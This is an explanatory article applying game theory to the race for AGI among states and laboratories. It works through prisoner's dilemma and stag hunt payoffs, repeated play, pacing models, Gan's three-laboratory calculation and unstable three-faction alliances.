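# Game theory and the struggle for AGI: alliances, betrayal and secrets among rival factions

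## What is being modelled, and in what terms?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid its foundations in 1944, and researchers have since used it to study auctions, animal behaviour, arms races and nuclear deterrence. In the last ten years, some have applied it to the struggle over who will control the first artificial general intelligence.

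Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people can. Some authors instead model superintelligence (ASI), a system that far exceeds people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might be as far above humans as humans are above frogs or fieldmice. The competitors in most of the models are the United States and China, but they could equally be companies, or groups inside a company or government with different goals from their colleagues. A "faction" here is any actor that the modeller treats as one player with one goal.

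### The prize

With most technologies, coming second does little harm. A firm that copies a good design a year late can still sell it. Why should AGI be different?

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps, and the usual answer comes from the one it calls the dominance doctrine. This camp argues that once AI systems can do AI research themselves, progress will no longer depend on human researchers, so a faction that reaches this point with even a small lead will see that lead grow. The leader would then apply its systems to weapons, cyberattack and missile defence, and to the factories that produce the hardware. Eventually it could disarm its rivals with little loss to itself and shut down their AI programmes, by threat or by force.

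Researchers call that final position a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all the others. Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, which *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adopts, sets the bar at "complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) requires that the holder get its way across all levers of power and be able to keep doing so indefinitely. Not everyone agrees that AGI would confer such an advantage, and the economist Jason Furman, in Homeland Security News Wire's *Who'll Win AI Race?*, sees no finish line at all. But the models depend on this assumption, or something close to it, because a race needs an end point. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remark, nobody races to reach a particular GDP, and if AGI brought only ordinary wealth, the losers could catch up later.

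A decisive strategic advantage is also very hard to share. By definition, two rivals cannot both hold one, so Rendall and colleagues write that at most one party can win. The winner could share the medicines and economic growth that AGI might bring, but it would also decide whether to keep sharing them. The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as a single number, the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 (winning brings no edge over the loser) to 1 (the winner takes everything). At values in between, the loser still gets some of the spill-over benefits.

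Then there is the danger. An AGI whose goals its makers have got wrong might escape their control, and the harm would not stop at the winner's border. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a compact formula for what the first faction to deploy AGI can expect:

(1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

V is the value of a working AGI, and S is the share of it that goes to the runner-up, which is close to zero in a winner-takes-all contest. π is the probability that the system does what its makers intend, D is the loss from the catastrophe if it does not, and I is what the faction spent on building it. In an invented example, V is 100, S is zero, π is 0.8 and I is 10. If the faction puts the loss from a catastrophe at 200, winning is worth 80 − 40 − 10 = 30. If it puts the loss at 400, winning is worth 80 − 80 − 10 = −10, and the faction would have done better not to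 enter, provided that nobody else deployed an AGI either. The proviso is needed because a catastrophe would strike a faction that stayed out just as it would strike the one that built the AGI.

The views of the two other camps in the survey by Amadori and colleagues fit the same formula. Believers in the extinction doctrine expect people to lose control of superintelligence, so for them π is small, D is enormous and the prize is a mistake to pursue. Believers in the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without giving anyone power over anyone else, so for them S is well above zero and D is modest. Anyone who builds a model around a prize has therefore already taken a side in this disagreement.

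### Goals that cannot all be met

For some factions, owning AGI is the goal. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, and President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins. Others want ownership as a means to another goal. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, argues in GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan* that the United States should build a lead over China and then use it to prioritise safety.

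Others talk about sharing the benefits of AGI. The best-known plan comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on AI whom Amadori and colleagues quote at length. He proposes that once it is clear the United States will win, it should offer China and other adversaries a deal. They would receive a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee of non-interference in return for accepting a regime that stops the technology from spreading. Because the United States would set the terms, the Chinese government might not see much difference between this deal and outright American ownership of the technology.

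Some people want nobody to build superintelligence, at least for now. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a call to prohibit its development until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable, and the public supports it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, signed the call. According to Roussel and colleagues, two of whom belong to the institute, the institute's polling found that 64% of Americans want superintelligence held back until its developers can show it is safe.

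Two factions that each want to own AGI cannot both succeed, nor can one that wants to own it and one that wants to prevent it. A faction that wants to share it might be content with several outcomes, but only if it trusts whoever ends up in charge. A model represents all these differences as the numbers each faction assigns to the outcomes. "A builds a safe AGI in March" might be worth 100 to A, 40 to a rival that expects a share and −50 to one that expects to be ruled.

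### Players, strategies and payoffs

To describe a contest as a game, a modeller lists the players, the strategies available to each, and the payoff each would receive from every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan that fixes what a player will do at every point where it may have to choose, given what it then knows. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome. Often only the order of the payoffs matters, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers not to rely on the figures in their tables for anything more. When chance is involved, as in the formula above, the sizes of the payoffs matter too.

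Suppose factions A and B have agreed to build AGI together in a single laboratory, and each must name the host country without knowing which one the other will name. Each wants to host. If they name different countries, the project collapses. The payoffs below come from the Battle of the Sexes, a standard textbook game, as presented in van Damme's (2014) encyclopedia entry *Non-Cooperative Games*. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

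| | B names A's country | B names B's country |
|---|---|---|
| **A names A's country** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A names B's country** | 0, 0 | 1, 5 |

A player's best reply is the strategy that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. If B names A's country, A's best reply is to name it too (5 against 0). If B names its own country, A's best reply is again to name the same one (1 against 0). An equilibrium is a set of choices in which everyone is playing a best reply, so no faction can gain by changing only its own choice. This game has two, one at each site, and the table gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

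In a third equilibrium, both sides choose at random. If each names its own country five times in six, neither can do better by changing its strategy. They then agree in only 10 cases out of 36, and each can expect a payoff of 5/6, which is less than the 1 it would get if both settled on the other side's country. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium, provided players may randomise. Some games have no equilibrium otherwise. For example, if a guard can watch one of two doors and a thief can try one of them, then whatever fixed pair of choices they make, one of the two will want to switch.

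Neither faction in the table has a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best for it whatever the other does, but changing a single payoff would give A one. Suppose A could build a passable AGI at home if the joint project collapsed, so that it gets 2 instead of 0 when it names its own country and B refuses. Naming its own country is then better for A whether B agrees (5 against 0) or refuses (2 against 1). B can work this out, and its best reply is to accept A's site and a payoff of 1. A gets the site it wants because it has an alternative to the joint project, and it doesn't need to threaten B.

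A player with a dominant strategy is easy to predict, because one need not guess what it believes about its rivals. Much of the quarrel over AGI is about whether racing is a dominant strategy. It would be in a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is dominant for each player though all would be better off if all cooperated, but not in a stag hunt, where cooperating is best if the others cooperate and defecting is best if they defect. *Dominance Solvability in Random Games* (Alon, Rudov and Yariv, 2021) calculates how rare dominant strategies are when payoffs are ordered at random. Suppose a player has two strategies and its rival has n. The first strategy beats the second against any one of the rival's choices with probability 1/2, and against all n with probability (1/2)ⁿ. The second is equally likely to win throughout, so the player has a dominant strategy with probability (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹. That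 is 1/2 when the rival has two strategies, 1/4 for three, 1/8 for four and 1/512 for ten.

Adding players has the same effect, because the result depends on how many combinations of choices the rivals can make. If a faction and its three rivals each have two options, the rivals can make eight combinations, and the faction has a dominant strategy in one of every 128 such games.

A game can still yield a single answer if players keep ruling out strategies that are always worse than another, first their own and then those of rivals who reason the same way. B did this when it saw that A would never name B's country. By the formula of Alon and colleagues, this method gives a single answer in three quarters of random games where each player has two strategies. If one player has ten strategies instead of two, the share falls to about 35%, and with a hundred it falls to about 11%. The payoffs of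 a real contest are not random, so these figures are not the odds that racing for AGI is dominant, but they do put the burden of proof on anyone who says it is.

All the other games have to be analysed using equilibrium, and the reasons to expect players to reach one are weaker than its fame suggests. Van Damme recounts that Nash gave two. The first is that perfectly rational players who all know the theory's answer will stick to it only if it is an equilibrium, which is little help when the theory gives more than one answer. The second is that people who play the same game many times learn what works, but the race to build the first AGI will happen only once.

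### Promises that bind and promises that do not

Game theory has two branches, misleadingly named "cooperative" and "non-cooperative". Van Damme explains that players pursue their own interests just as single-mindedly in both, and that the branches differ in what players can do. In non-cooperative theory, each player chooses alone, and a promise binds only if the rules of the game make it binding. Nash built this branch on the "absence of coalitions". In cooperative theory, players can negotiate, pay one another and form coalitions (sets of factions that act together), and an outside enforcer, Nash's "umpire", holds them to their agreements.

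The dispute over the laboratory has a different outcome in each of the two branches. Either site yields a total payoff of 6. If payoffs can be transferred like money and contracts are binding, A can host the laboratory and pay B 2, which leaves each with 3, and the choice of site no longer matters. Without an enforcer, B has reason to doubt that A would pay once the laboratory was built on A's soil.

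Cooperative theorists assume that agreements will be enforced, so they study which groups will form and how they will divide the gains. Their basic tool is a list of how much each possible coalition can secure by acting together. Non-cooperative theorists ask whether anyone would keep the agreement. Nash regarded his own branch, non-cooperative theory, as more fundamental because negotiations can always be written into the game as moves. Van Damme agrees but adds that the resulting game may be too complicated to be of much use.

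A struggle for AGI can have features of both cooperative and non-cooperative games. Two companies in one country can sign a contract and go to court to enforce it. No court could make the United States or China hand over an AGI, so their rivalry is much closer to the non-cooperative case. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might itself enable states to make binding commitments, but that would help only after somebody had built it.

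### Three factions

Many of the AGI models have only two players. Roussel and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that few states have the necessary computing power and talent. However, a two-player model can't include alliances against a third party, and von Neumann and Morgenstern held that choosing an ally becomes crucial once a game has more than two players.

Three factions, A, B and C, have strengths of 5, 4 and 3. Strength might be computing power alone, or computing power combined with research progress and economic size. A group needs more than half the total of 12, so at least 7, to take the prize, which means no faction can win alone. Factions outside the winning group get nothing.

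The example is otherwise as simple as possible. The factions' strengths are fixed and known to all three. An alliance's strength is the sum of its members' strengths, although two real laboratories that merged might well fall short of that sum. The AGI works as its makers intend, so there is no risk of catastrophe. The rule determines who wins, but it does not specify how the winners divide the prize or require them to stay allied once they have it.

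## Is racing for AGI a dominant strategy?

An analysis of alliances can start with the simpler case of two factions that have nobody else to ally with. Many commentators think it's obvious that both would race, because racing is a dominant strategy. A small table is enough to test that claim.

### One table, three games

In an example with invented figures, two equally capable factions, A and B, each choose whether to race for AGI or hold back. Racing means skimping on safety work to go faster. Controlling a working AGI is worth 1, and seeing the rival control it is worth 0. If both hold back, they develop AGI slowly and safely, and each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. If only one races, it is certain to build AGI first, but there is a 10% chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe, in which each faction loses C. If both race, each again has an even chance of winning, and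 the chance of a catastrophe is 15%.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.1C, 0.9 − 0.1C |
| **A races** | 0.9 − 0.1C, −0.1C | 0.425 − 0.15C, 0.425 − 0.15C |

The 0.425 is an 85% chance of avoiding a catastrophe multiplied by a 50% chance of winning. C is on the same scale as the other payoffs, so if C is 4, the drop from a safe defeat to a catastrophe is four times as large for either faction as the drop from victory to a safe defeat.

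Suppose A expects B to hold back. A then compares 0.9 − 0.1C with 0.5, and racing is better if C is below 4. Now suppose A expects B to race. A faces a 10% chance of catastrophe even if it does nothing. By racing too, it adds 5 percentage points to that risk and gains 0.425 from its chance of winning, so racing is better as long as 0.05C is less than 0.425, which means C below 8.5. The two cutoffs, 4 and 8.5, divide the possible values of C into three ranges, with a different game in each. The payoffs to A are:

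| C | Both hold back | A races alone | A alone holds back | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.125 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.475 | Stag hunt |
| 10 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −1 | −1.075 | Restraint is dominant |

When C is 2, A does better by racing than by holding back, whether B holds back (0.7 against 0.5) or races (0.125 against −0.2). The same is true of B, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and get 0.125 each, although each would get 0.5 if both held back.

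When C is 6, A should hold back if B does (a payoff of 0.5 against 0.3) and race if B does (−0.475 against −0.6). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria, as in a stag hunt. That game is named after a story about hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while each is tempted to go after a hare. In the version in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a player should cooperate if it thinks its partner is more likely than not to cooperate.

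The higher C is, the less A needs to trust B before holding back in the AGI race. When C is 4.5, A should hold back only if it thinks B is more than 80% likely to do the same. That threshold drops to about 38% when C is 6 and to 6% when C is 8.

When C is 10, A does better by holding back whether or not B races. If B races, A expects −1 from holding back and slightly less from racing.

So far both factions have put the same value on C. If they disagree about it, one faction's fear of catastrophe is not enough to prevent a race. Suppose A believes that C is 10 and B believes that it is 2. A will hold back and B will race. Based on their own estimates of C, B expects a payoff of 0.7 and A expects −1.

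### The case for racing

The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), also published by RAND, applies it to the United States and China. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The model assumes that one of them will develop AGI. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, and if only one accelerates, it is more likely to be first. If either accelerates, the model lowers both countries' payoffs to represent misuse, loss of control or war.

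Suppose the winner gets 100 and the runner-up 20, and a country that keeps to the baseline against an accelerating rival has a 20% chance of winning. If both keep to the baseline, each expects 60. A country that accelerates alone expects 84 minus the shared cost, so accelerating gains it 24 before that cost. Accelerating is dominant if the shared cost is below 24. If the cost is higher, neither country gains by accelerating alone, and the game is a stag hunt (Abraham and colleagues call it a coordination game).

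Restraint never becomes dominant in this model, however high the shared cost. Once the rival has accelerated, both countries already bear that cost, and a country that accelerates too does not add to it. It regains its even chance, which is worth 24 more than staying at the baseline. Similarly, if the chance of catastrophe in the first table is 10% whether one faction races or both do, the cutoff at 8.5 disappears and racing is the best reply to racing at any value of C. Abraham and colleagues list the assumption that a second racer adds nothing to the shared cost among those that later work might change, and say that players' strategies would change with it.

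Root (2026), also writing for RAND, reaches a bleaker result in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. His simplest model is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other.

Sabotage can be a dominant strategy. Suppose winning is worth 1, and an attack on the rival's programme uses up resources worth 0.1 and moves 20 percentage points of the chance of winning from the victim to the attacker. The attacker gains 0.2 in expected value, for a net gain of 0.1, whether or not the rival also attacks. If both attack, their odds return to even and each is 0.1 worse off than if neither had. Slowing one's own research doesn't remove the incentive to attack, so an agreement that covered only the speed of development would leave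 it in place.

Root then adds the "wonder weapons" an AGI breakthrough might yield, repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry worse. Conditions in which the two countries might cooperate to stop AGI from spreading appear only when he includes risks that accumulate for everyone, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation. His most pessimistic results, like the top row of the second table, depend on catastrophe being absent or doing little damage.

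### The case for restraint

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), as summarised by Roussel and colleagues, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence maximises two existential threats: loss of control and war between great powers. On their account, rational states would therefore do better if they all showed restraint, and the game is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt.

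The first table leaves out the danger of war. Suppose that once either faction races, there is an additional 10% chance of a war that is as bad for both sides as an AI catastrophe. The total risk is then 20% with one racer and 25% with two. The lower cutoff falls from 4 to 1.5, because racing against a faction that holds back becomes much less attractive. The upper cutoff falls only from 8.5 to 7.5. So the danger of war turns many prisoner's dilemmas into stag hunts, but it gives a faction little extra reason to hold back when its rival is already racing.

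Roussel and colleagues make the stronger claim that pausing can be in a state's interest even if its rival races. In their model, two states choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. The model assumes that a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, while a state that pauses and wins has no such risk. They base the 15% on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes of this severity, though such surveys are better evidence of how widespread the worry is than of how large the risk is.

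In this model, racing improves a state's odds without guaranteeing victory. If the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and technological uncertainty has the middle value that Roussel and colleagues use, the formulas give a lone racer a 68% chance of winning. The risk of catastrophe is then about 10% (15% of 68%) if one state races and 15% if both do. These risks are almost the same as in the first table, but the cutoffs are far lower, at about 0.8 and 2.2 instead of 4 and 8.5, because racing adds only 18 percentage points to a state's chance of winning instead of 50.

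Cutting corners helps more when the result depends more closely on capability. With half as much uncertainty, a lone racer wins 82% of the time and the cutoffs rise to 1.6 and 8.9. The cutoffs fall again if the loser keeps some of the benefits.

Roussel and colleagues sort the possible outcomes into four "worlds". In Preemption, the only equilibrium is a race. In Trust, both a mutual race and a mutual pause are equilibria. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Subversion, which arises only when one state is ahead, the leader pauses and the state behind it races.

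As an example of Subversion, suppose the leader has a 73% chance of winning if both states make the same choice, and a catastrophe is as much worse than a safe defeat as victory is better (C = 1). If the laggard races, the leader does slightly better by pausing (an expected payoff of 0.50) than by racing (0.47), because it still has a 56% chance of winning and runs less risk. If the leader pauses, the laggard does better by racing (0.31) than by pausing (0.27), because its chance of winning rises from 27% to 44%, which outweighs the danger. Two equal states with the same C would be in the Trust world, where a mutual pause is possible, so a lead can make the leader more willing to pause and the laggard more willing to race.

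Roussel and colleagues concede that there seems to be little room for a moratorium at present, but they think that C, the perceived cost of losing control, is rising. They cite the open letters of 2023, polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the AI summit at Bletchley Park, and the AI safety institutes that followed. These are evidence of concern, but they do not measure how close governments are to the values of C at which they would pause. A government can sign a declaration and continue to race, for example, because C depends on how it would weigh a catastrophe against defeat by a rival.

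Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. If this means that neither state should break a pause that both are keeping, it is true over a wide range, since mutual restraint is an equilibrium in the first table whenever C is above 4. Recommending restraint to a state whose rival is racing would require showing that C is above 8.5.

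### Can a faction make itself safer by holding back?

Much of the disagreement is about how much danger a second racer adds. In the first table it is 5 percentage points, which puts the upper cutoff at 8.5. If it were 1 point, the cutoff would be 44.5, so a faction would join a race unless it thought a catastrophe was more than forty times as bad as defeat. If it were zero, as Abraham and colleagues assume, no catastrophe would be bad enough to keep a faction out.

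How much risk a second racer adds depends on where the danger comes from. If the first reckless AGI determines the outcome for everyone, and it would have been just as reckless without competition, a second racer adds almost no risk. If each AGI is a separate chance of an accident, or if a close competitor makes the leader take less care, the second racer adds considerable risk. People who agree on how bad a catastrophe would be can still disagree about racing because they disagree about the source of the danger.

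*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the source of the earlier formula for the value of deploying AGI first, takes the most extreme position. In the example given with that formula, an AGI worth 100 cost 10 to build and worked with probability 0.8. If a catastrophe caused a loss of 400, deploying the AGI was worth −10, so a faction would not deploy if nobody else did.

Now suppose the rival is about to deploy. A faction that waits gets nothing if the rival's AGI works and suffers the catastrophe if it does not, so its expected payoff is −80. Deploying first has an expected payoff of −10, which is better by 70. Raising the loss to 4,000 lowers the payoff to −800 for waiting and −730 for deploying, and the difference is still 70. The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels out of the comparison, however large it is.

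The paper uses the term "suicide region" for the cases in which factions rationally deploy at an expected loss. In the example, which leaves out the paper's more elaborate treatment of timing, the region covers every AGI worth between 12.5 and 62.5 if a catastrophe means a loss of 200, and the upper end rises to 112.5 if the loss is 400. A greater danger makes the region larger because it turns more deployments into losing ones without giving anyone a reason to wait. The paper also predicts that "warning shots", or disasters short of extinction, would fail to slow the race because the winner would still take everything. Sharing the prize would help more. In the example, going first would bring no advantage if the runner-up received about 44% of the value of a working AGI.

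Abraham and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a country whose rival has already accelerated, although they also find that a high enough cost makes restraint possible. The difference arises because they let both countries choose at the outset, whereas *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the race is under way and the rival is accelerating.

The risk of catastrophe cancels out completely only if the rival is certain to deploy and its AGI is exactly as dangerous as one's own. If a faction doubts that its rival will deploy, or if its own haste adds danger, part of the risk still counts against racing and can deter the faction.

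### When the race unfolds over time

In all the games so far, each faction chooses once. Real developers can speed up or slow down in response to what others do. This gives them a way to enforce an agreement without a court, because a faction that cheats can expect its rival to respond by racing.

Abraham and colleagues extend their model to repeated rounds. In every round there is some chance that AGI arrives and the game ends, and until then both countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress. To illustrate, we can keep the earlier figures, with a shared cost of 10, so that accelerating would be dominant in a single round. Each country's return per round is 3 if both stay at the baseline and 2 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 5. The countries agree to stay at the baseline, and if either breaks the agreement, both accelerate from then on, which game theorists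 call a grim trigger.

If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, keeping the agreement is worth 87 and breaking it is worth 73, so the agreement holds. If the chance is 50%, keeping it is worth 63 and breaking it is worth 65.5, so it fails. Punishment is a weaker deterrent when AGI is close because fewer rounds are likely to remain. The agreement also depends on neither country knowing which round will be the last. If they knew, both would race in that round, since no punishment could follow. They would then have no reason to hold back in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

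RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, which models states that cannot directly observe each other's compliance, also concludes that the threat of punishment fades as AGI begins to seem imminent. Fear of catastrophe deters some cheating, because a state that cheats shares the danger it creates, but a state that cheats to get AGI first will stop only if it expects its rival to find out. Repetition made matters worse in Root's models, so repeated play does not guarantee restraint by itself, and the outcome still depends on the payoffs and the chance of getting caught.

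The most careful treatment of pacing (deliberately slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up) is *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). It models two firms that can each choose any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the total distance it has covered.

A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a constant speed that the firms cannot affect. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster may strike at any time, and the hazard, or rate at which disasters occur, rises or stays the same as the firm moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm's profit rises with its own capability at a rate alpha and falls with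 its rival's at a smaller rate beta.

In an example where alpha is 2, beta is 1 and the speed of safety is 0.5, two firms start level, exactly on the threshold. If both pace, moving forward at 0.5, each firm's profit after one unit of time is 1.65 times its starting level, and neither has run any risk. If both race, each firm's profit is 2.72 times its starting level, provided there has been no disaster. At a constant hazard of 0.5, they have a 61% chance of avoiding one, and 61% of 2.72 is 1.65. Racing and pacing are then equally good for the pair, so a hazard of 0.5 is the lower cutoff. Below it, the firms gain more from racing than they lose from the danger, and pacing forever is not an equilibrium because either firm can secure the returns of a race by racing, whatever the other does.

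The upper cutoff concerns a firm whose rival will race no matter what and whose lead is large enough to last through the period. If the leader also races and survives, its profit again grows to 2.72 times the starting level. If it paces, its own progress raises its profit by as much as the rival's progress lowers it, so its profit stays at the starting level, without risk. Pacing is better only if the chance of surviving a period of racing is below 1 in 2.72, or 37%, which corresponds to a hazard of 1.0.

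With general values, the cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety. The arithmetic above used a constant hazard, whereas the real one may rise as the firms pull away from the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh therefore define an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make a race starting from the threshold worth exactly as much as the actual race. Their main theorem compares it with the cutoffs:

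| Effective hazard | What the theorem says |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing is an equilibrium, and lasting joint pacing is not |
| From 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above 1.0 | Pacing is an equilibrium, and always racing is not |

Racing can be a dominant strategy for each firm even if both would be better off slowing down together. When both firms slow, each gives up some of its own progress but is harmed less by the other's. A firm that slows alone gives up the same progress without that reduction in harm.

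Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with an effective hazard of 0.9, where the leader has reached the threshold with a small lead and considers pacing until its rival catches up. Racing at once is worth 0.345 to the leader, measured against its initial rate of profit. If the rival keeps racing after catching up, pacing is worth only 0.340, so the leader should not slow down. If the rival would pace too after catching up, pacing would be worth 0.370 to the leader by their formulas. The leader's decision therefore depends on what it expects the rival to do once the lead is gone. This is the same structure as a stag hunt, except that the leader can move first and watch the rival's response.

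Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier. If safety moved at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4. But firms would still need trust, because when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing remains a possible equilibrium even if safety moves almost as fast as the firms can. Firms that place more weight on the future also find pacing easier to sustain.

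In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger encourages restraint, unlike in the suicide region, because a leader who slows down reduces the danger and gives up only some profit. No firm ever wins the race or gains a decisive strategic advantage, and a firm that falls behind continues to earn money. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but a government that expects defeat to be permanent is closer to the player in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Fudenberg and Koh's basic model also assumes that firms can always observe each other's capability, and hidden progress makes pacing harder.

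### How much faster is a race?

Racing and holding back are matters of degree, and an equilibrium in which everyone races might be only a little faster than a cooperative one. Gan (2026) tries to measure the difference in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three laboratories each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. The model covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any one laboratory destroys what all three stand to gain.

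Gan compares racing with a common rule that has every laboratory spend the same share of its computing power on capabilities, set to maximise their joint payoff. Racing laboratories spend half of their computing power on capabilities, take 18 months to reach AGI and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under the rule, they would spend 0.06%, take 69 months and run a 6% risk.

The gap is so wide because a laboratory that slows down alone gains less safety than it would if all three slowed down, and it also worsens its odds of winning. Delay is valuable in the model because safety knowledge builds up each month and makes every later stage less dangerous. At the racing pace, one more month for all three laboratories would raise the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from 25% to about 27%. A laboratory that slows down alone achieves only about a third of that improvement, which adds about 2.75% to its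 expected payoff. But the extra month also lowers its expected payoff by about 2.75%, of which 0.25% comes from waiting and 2.5% from worse odds of winning the commercial prize. The gain and the loss balance, so it stays at the racing pace. Under a common rule, nobody's odds of winning get worse, so the loss from a month's delay is only the 0.25%. The laboratories should then keep slowing down until the safety gain from another month adds no more than 0.25% to their expected payoffs.

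The risk is high both because the laboratories compete for the prize and because each controls only part of the danger. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the laboratories would take 55 months and the risk would fall from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that the common rule achieves. But the share attributed to the contest depends on which cause is removed first, because each magnifies the other. If each laboratory first counts all the danger from its own research while the contest continues, the risk falls to 33%, and ending the contest then accounts for only the remaining 39% of the improvement. Gan reports an average of about 65% for the contest over the two orders.

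The numbers are illustrative, and some that look like results are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories would devote half of their computing power to capabilities, then adjusted the importance of arriving early until the model produced that share. The 69 months is a result of the model, which took the 18 months as an input.

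These results depend heavily on the inputs. If arriving early mattered half as much, racing laboratories would take 29 months, and the risk would be 49%. If the common rule could delay AGI by at most a year, its best result would be 30 months and a 47% risk. If safety knowledge did not accumulate, a slower pace would only expose everyone to danger for longer, so even a common rule would not slow the laboratories down. The calculation also leaves out what customers would lose by waiting, so the 69-month pace is best for the laboratories' own final payoffs but not necessarily for society.

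If Gan's model has two laboratories instead of three, each uses 11% of its computing power for capabilities, they take about 28 months and the risk is 53%. With four, each uses as much as the model permits, and the risk reaches 81%. These comparisons assume that the total hazard at any given research share doesn't depend on the number of laboratories. If each laboratory instead has a fixed hazard of its own, an extra competitor can lead the others to use less computing power for capabilities, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one laboratory to five.

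## Which alliances should form, and why do they keep changing?

A third competitor adds to the danger of a race, but it also gives each of the others a possible ally. In the example set up earlier, factions A, B and C have strengths of 5, 4 and 3, so any two together hold more than half of the total of 12 and can take the prize. Mathematicians, sociologists, political scientists and economists have all produced theories about who would join forces in such a contest, and these theories give different answers for the same three strengths.

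### No deal is safe from a better offer

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the winners can divide it however they like. B and C form an alliance and agree to take 50 each. A, which would get nothing, offers C 60 to change sides and keeps 40. Both gain, so C leaves B. B would now get nothing, so it offers A 60 and keeps 40. A accepts, so C offers B an even split. B accepts, and B and C are allied again on their original terms.

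| Alliance | A gets | B gets | C gets | Next offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 0 | 50 | 50 | A offers C 60 |
| A and C | 40 | 0 | 60 | B offers A 60 |
| A and B | 60 | 40 | 0 | C offers B 50 |

Each new deal is better for both factions that make it and gives the third a strong reason to make the next offer, so alliances can keep changing even though no faction has made a mistake.

No division can end the bidding in this example, because the core is empty. The core is the set of divisions that no group of factions can improve on for all its members by making a separate deal. *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* (Shenoy, 1978) credits the idea to the mathematicians Donald Gillies and Lloyd Shapley. To prove that the core is empty here, let a, b and c be the shares of A, B and C.

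1. Any two factions can take the whole 100, so a division is safe only if a + b, a + c and b + c are each at least 100.
2. Adding the three conditions gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 300, so the shares must add up to at least 150.
3. The prize is only 100, so no division is safe.

Even so, some divisions are more stable than others. If all three factions share equally, any two of them hold about 67 together and could get 100 through a separate deal, a gain of about 33. If B and C take 50 each, A and C hold 50 together and could get 100, a gain of 50. An equal three-way split would therefore survive if changing sides used up a third of the prize, while the alliance of B and C would survive only if it used up half. Two laboratories that have merged their staff and computers might well lose that much by changing sides, but two governments that have exchanged assurances probably would not.

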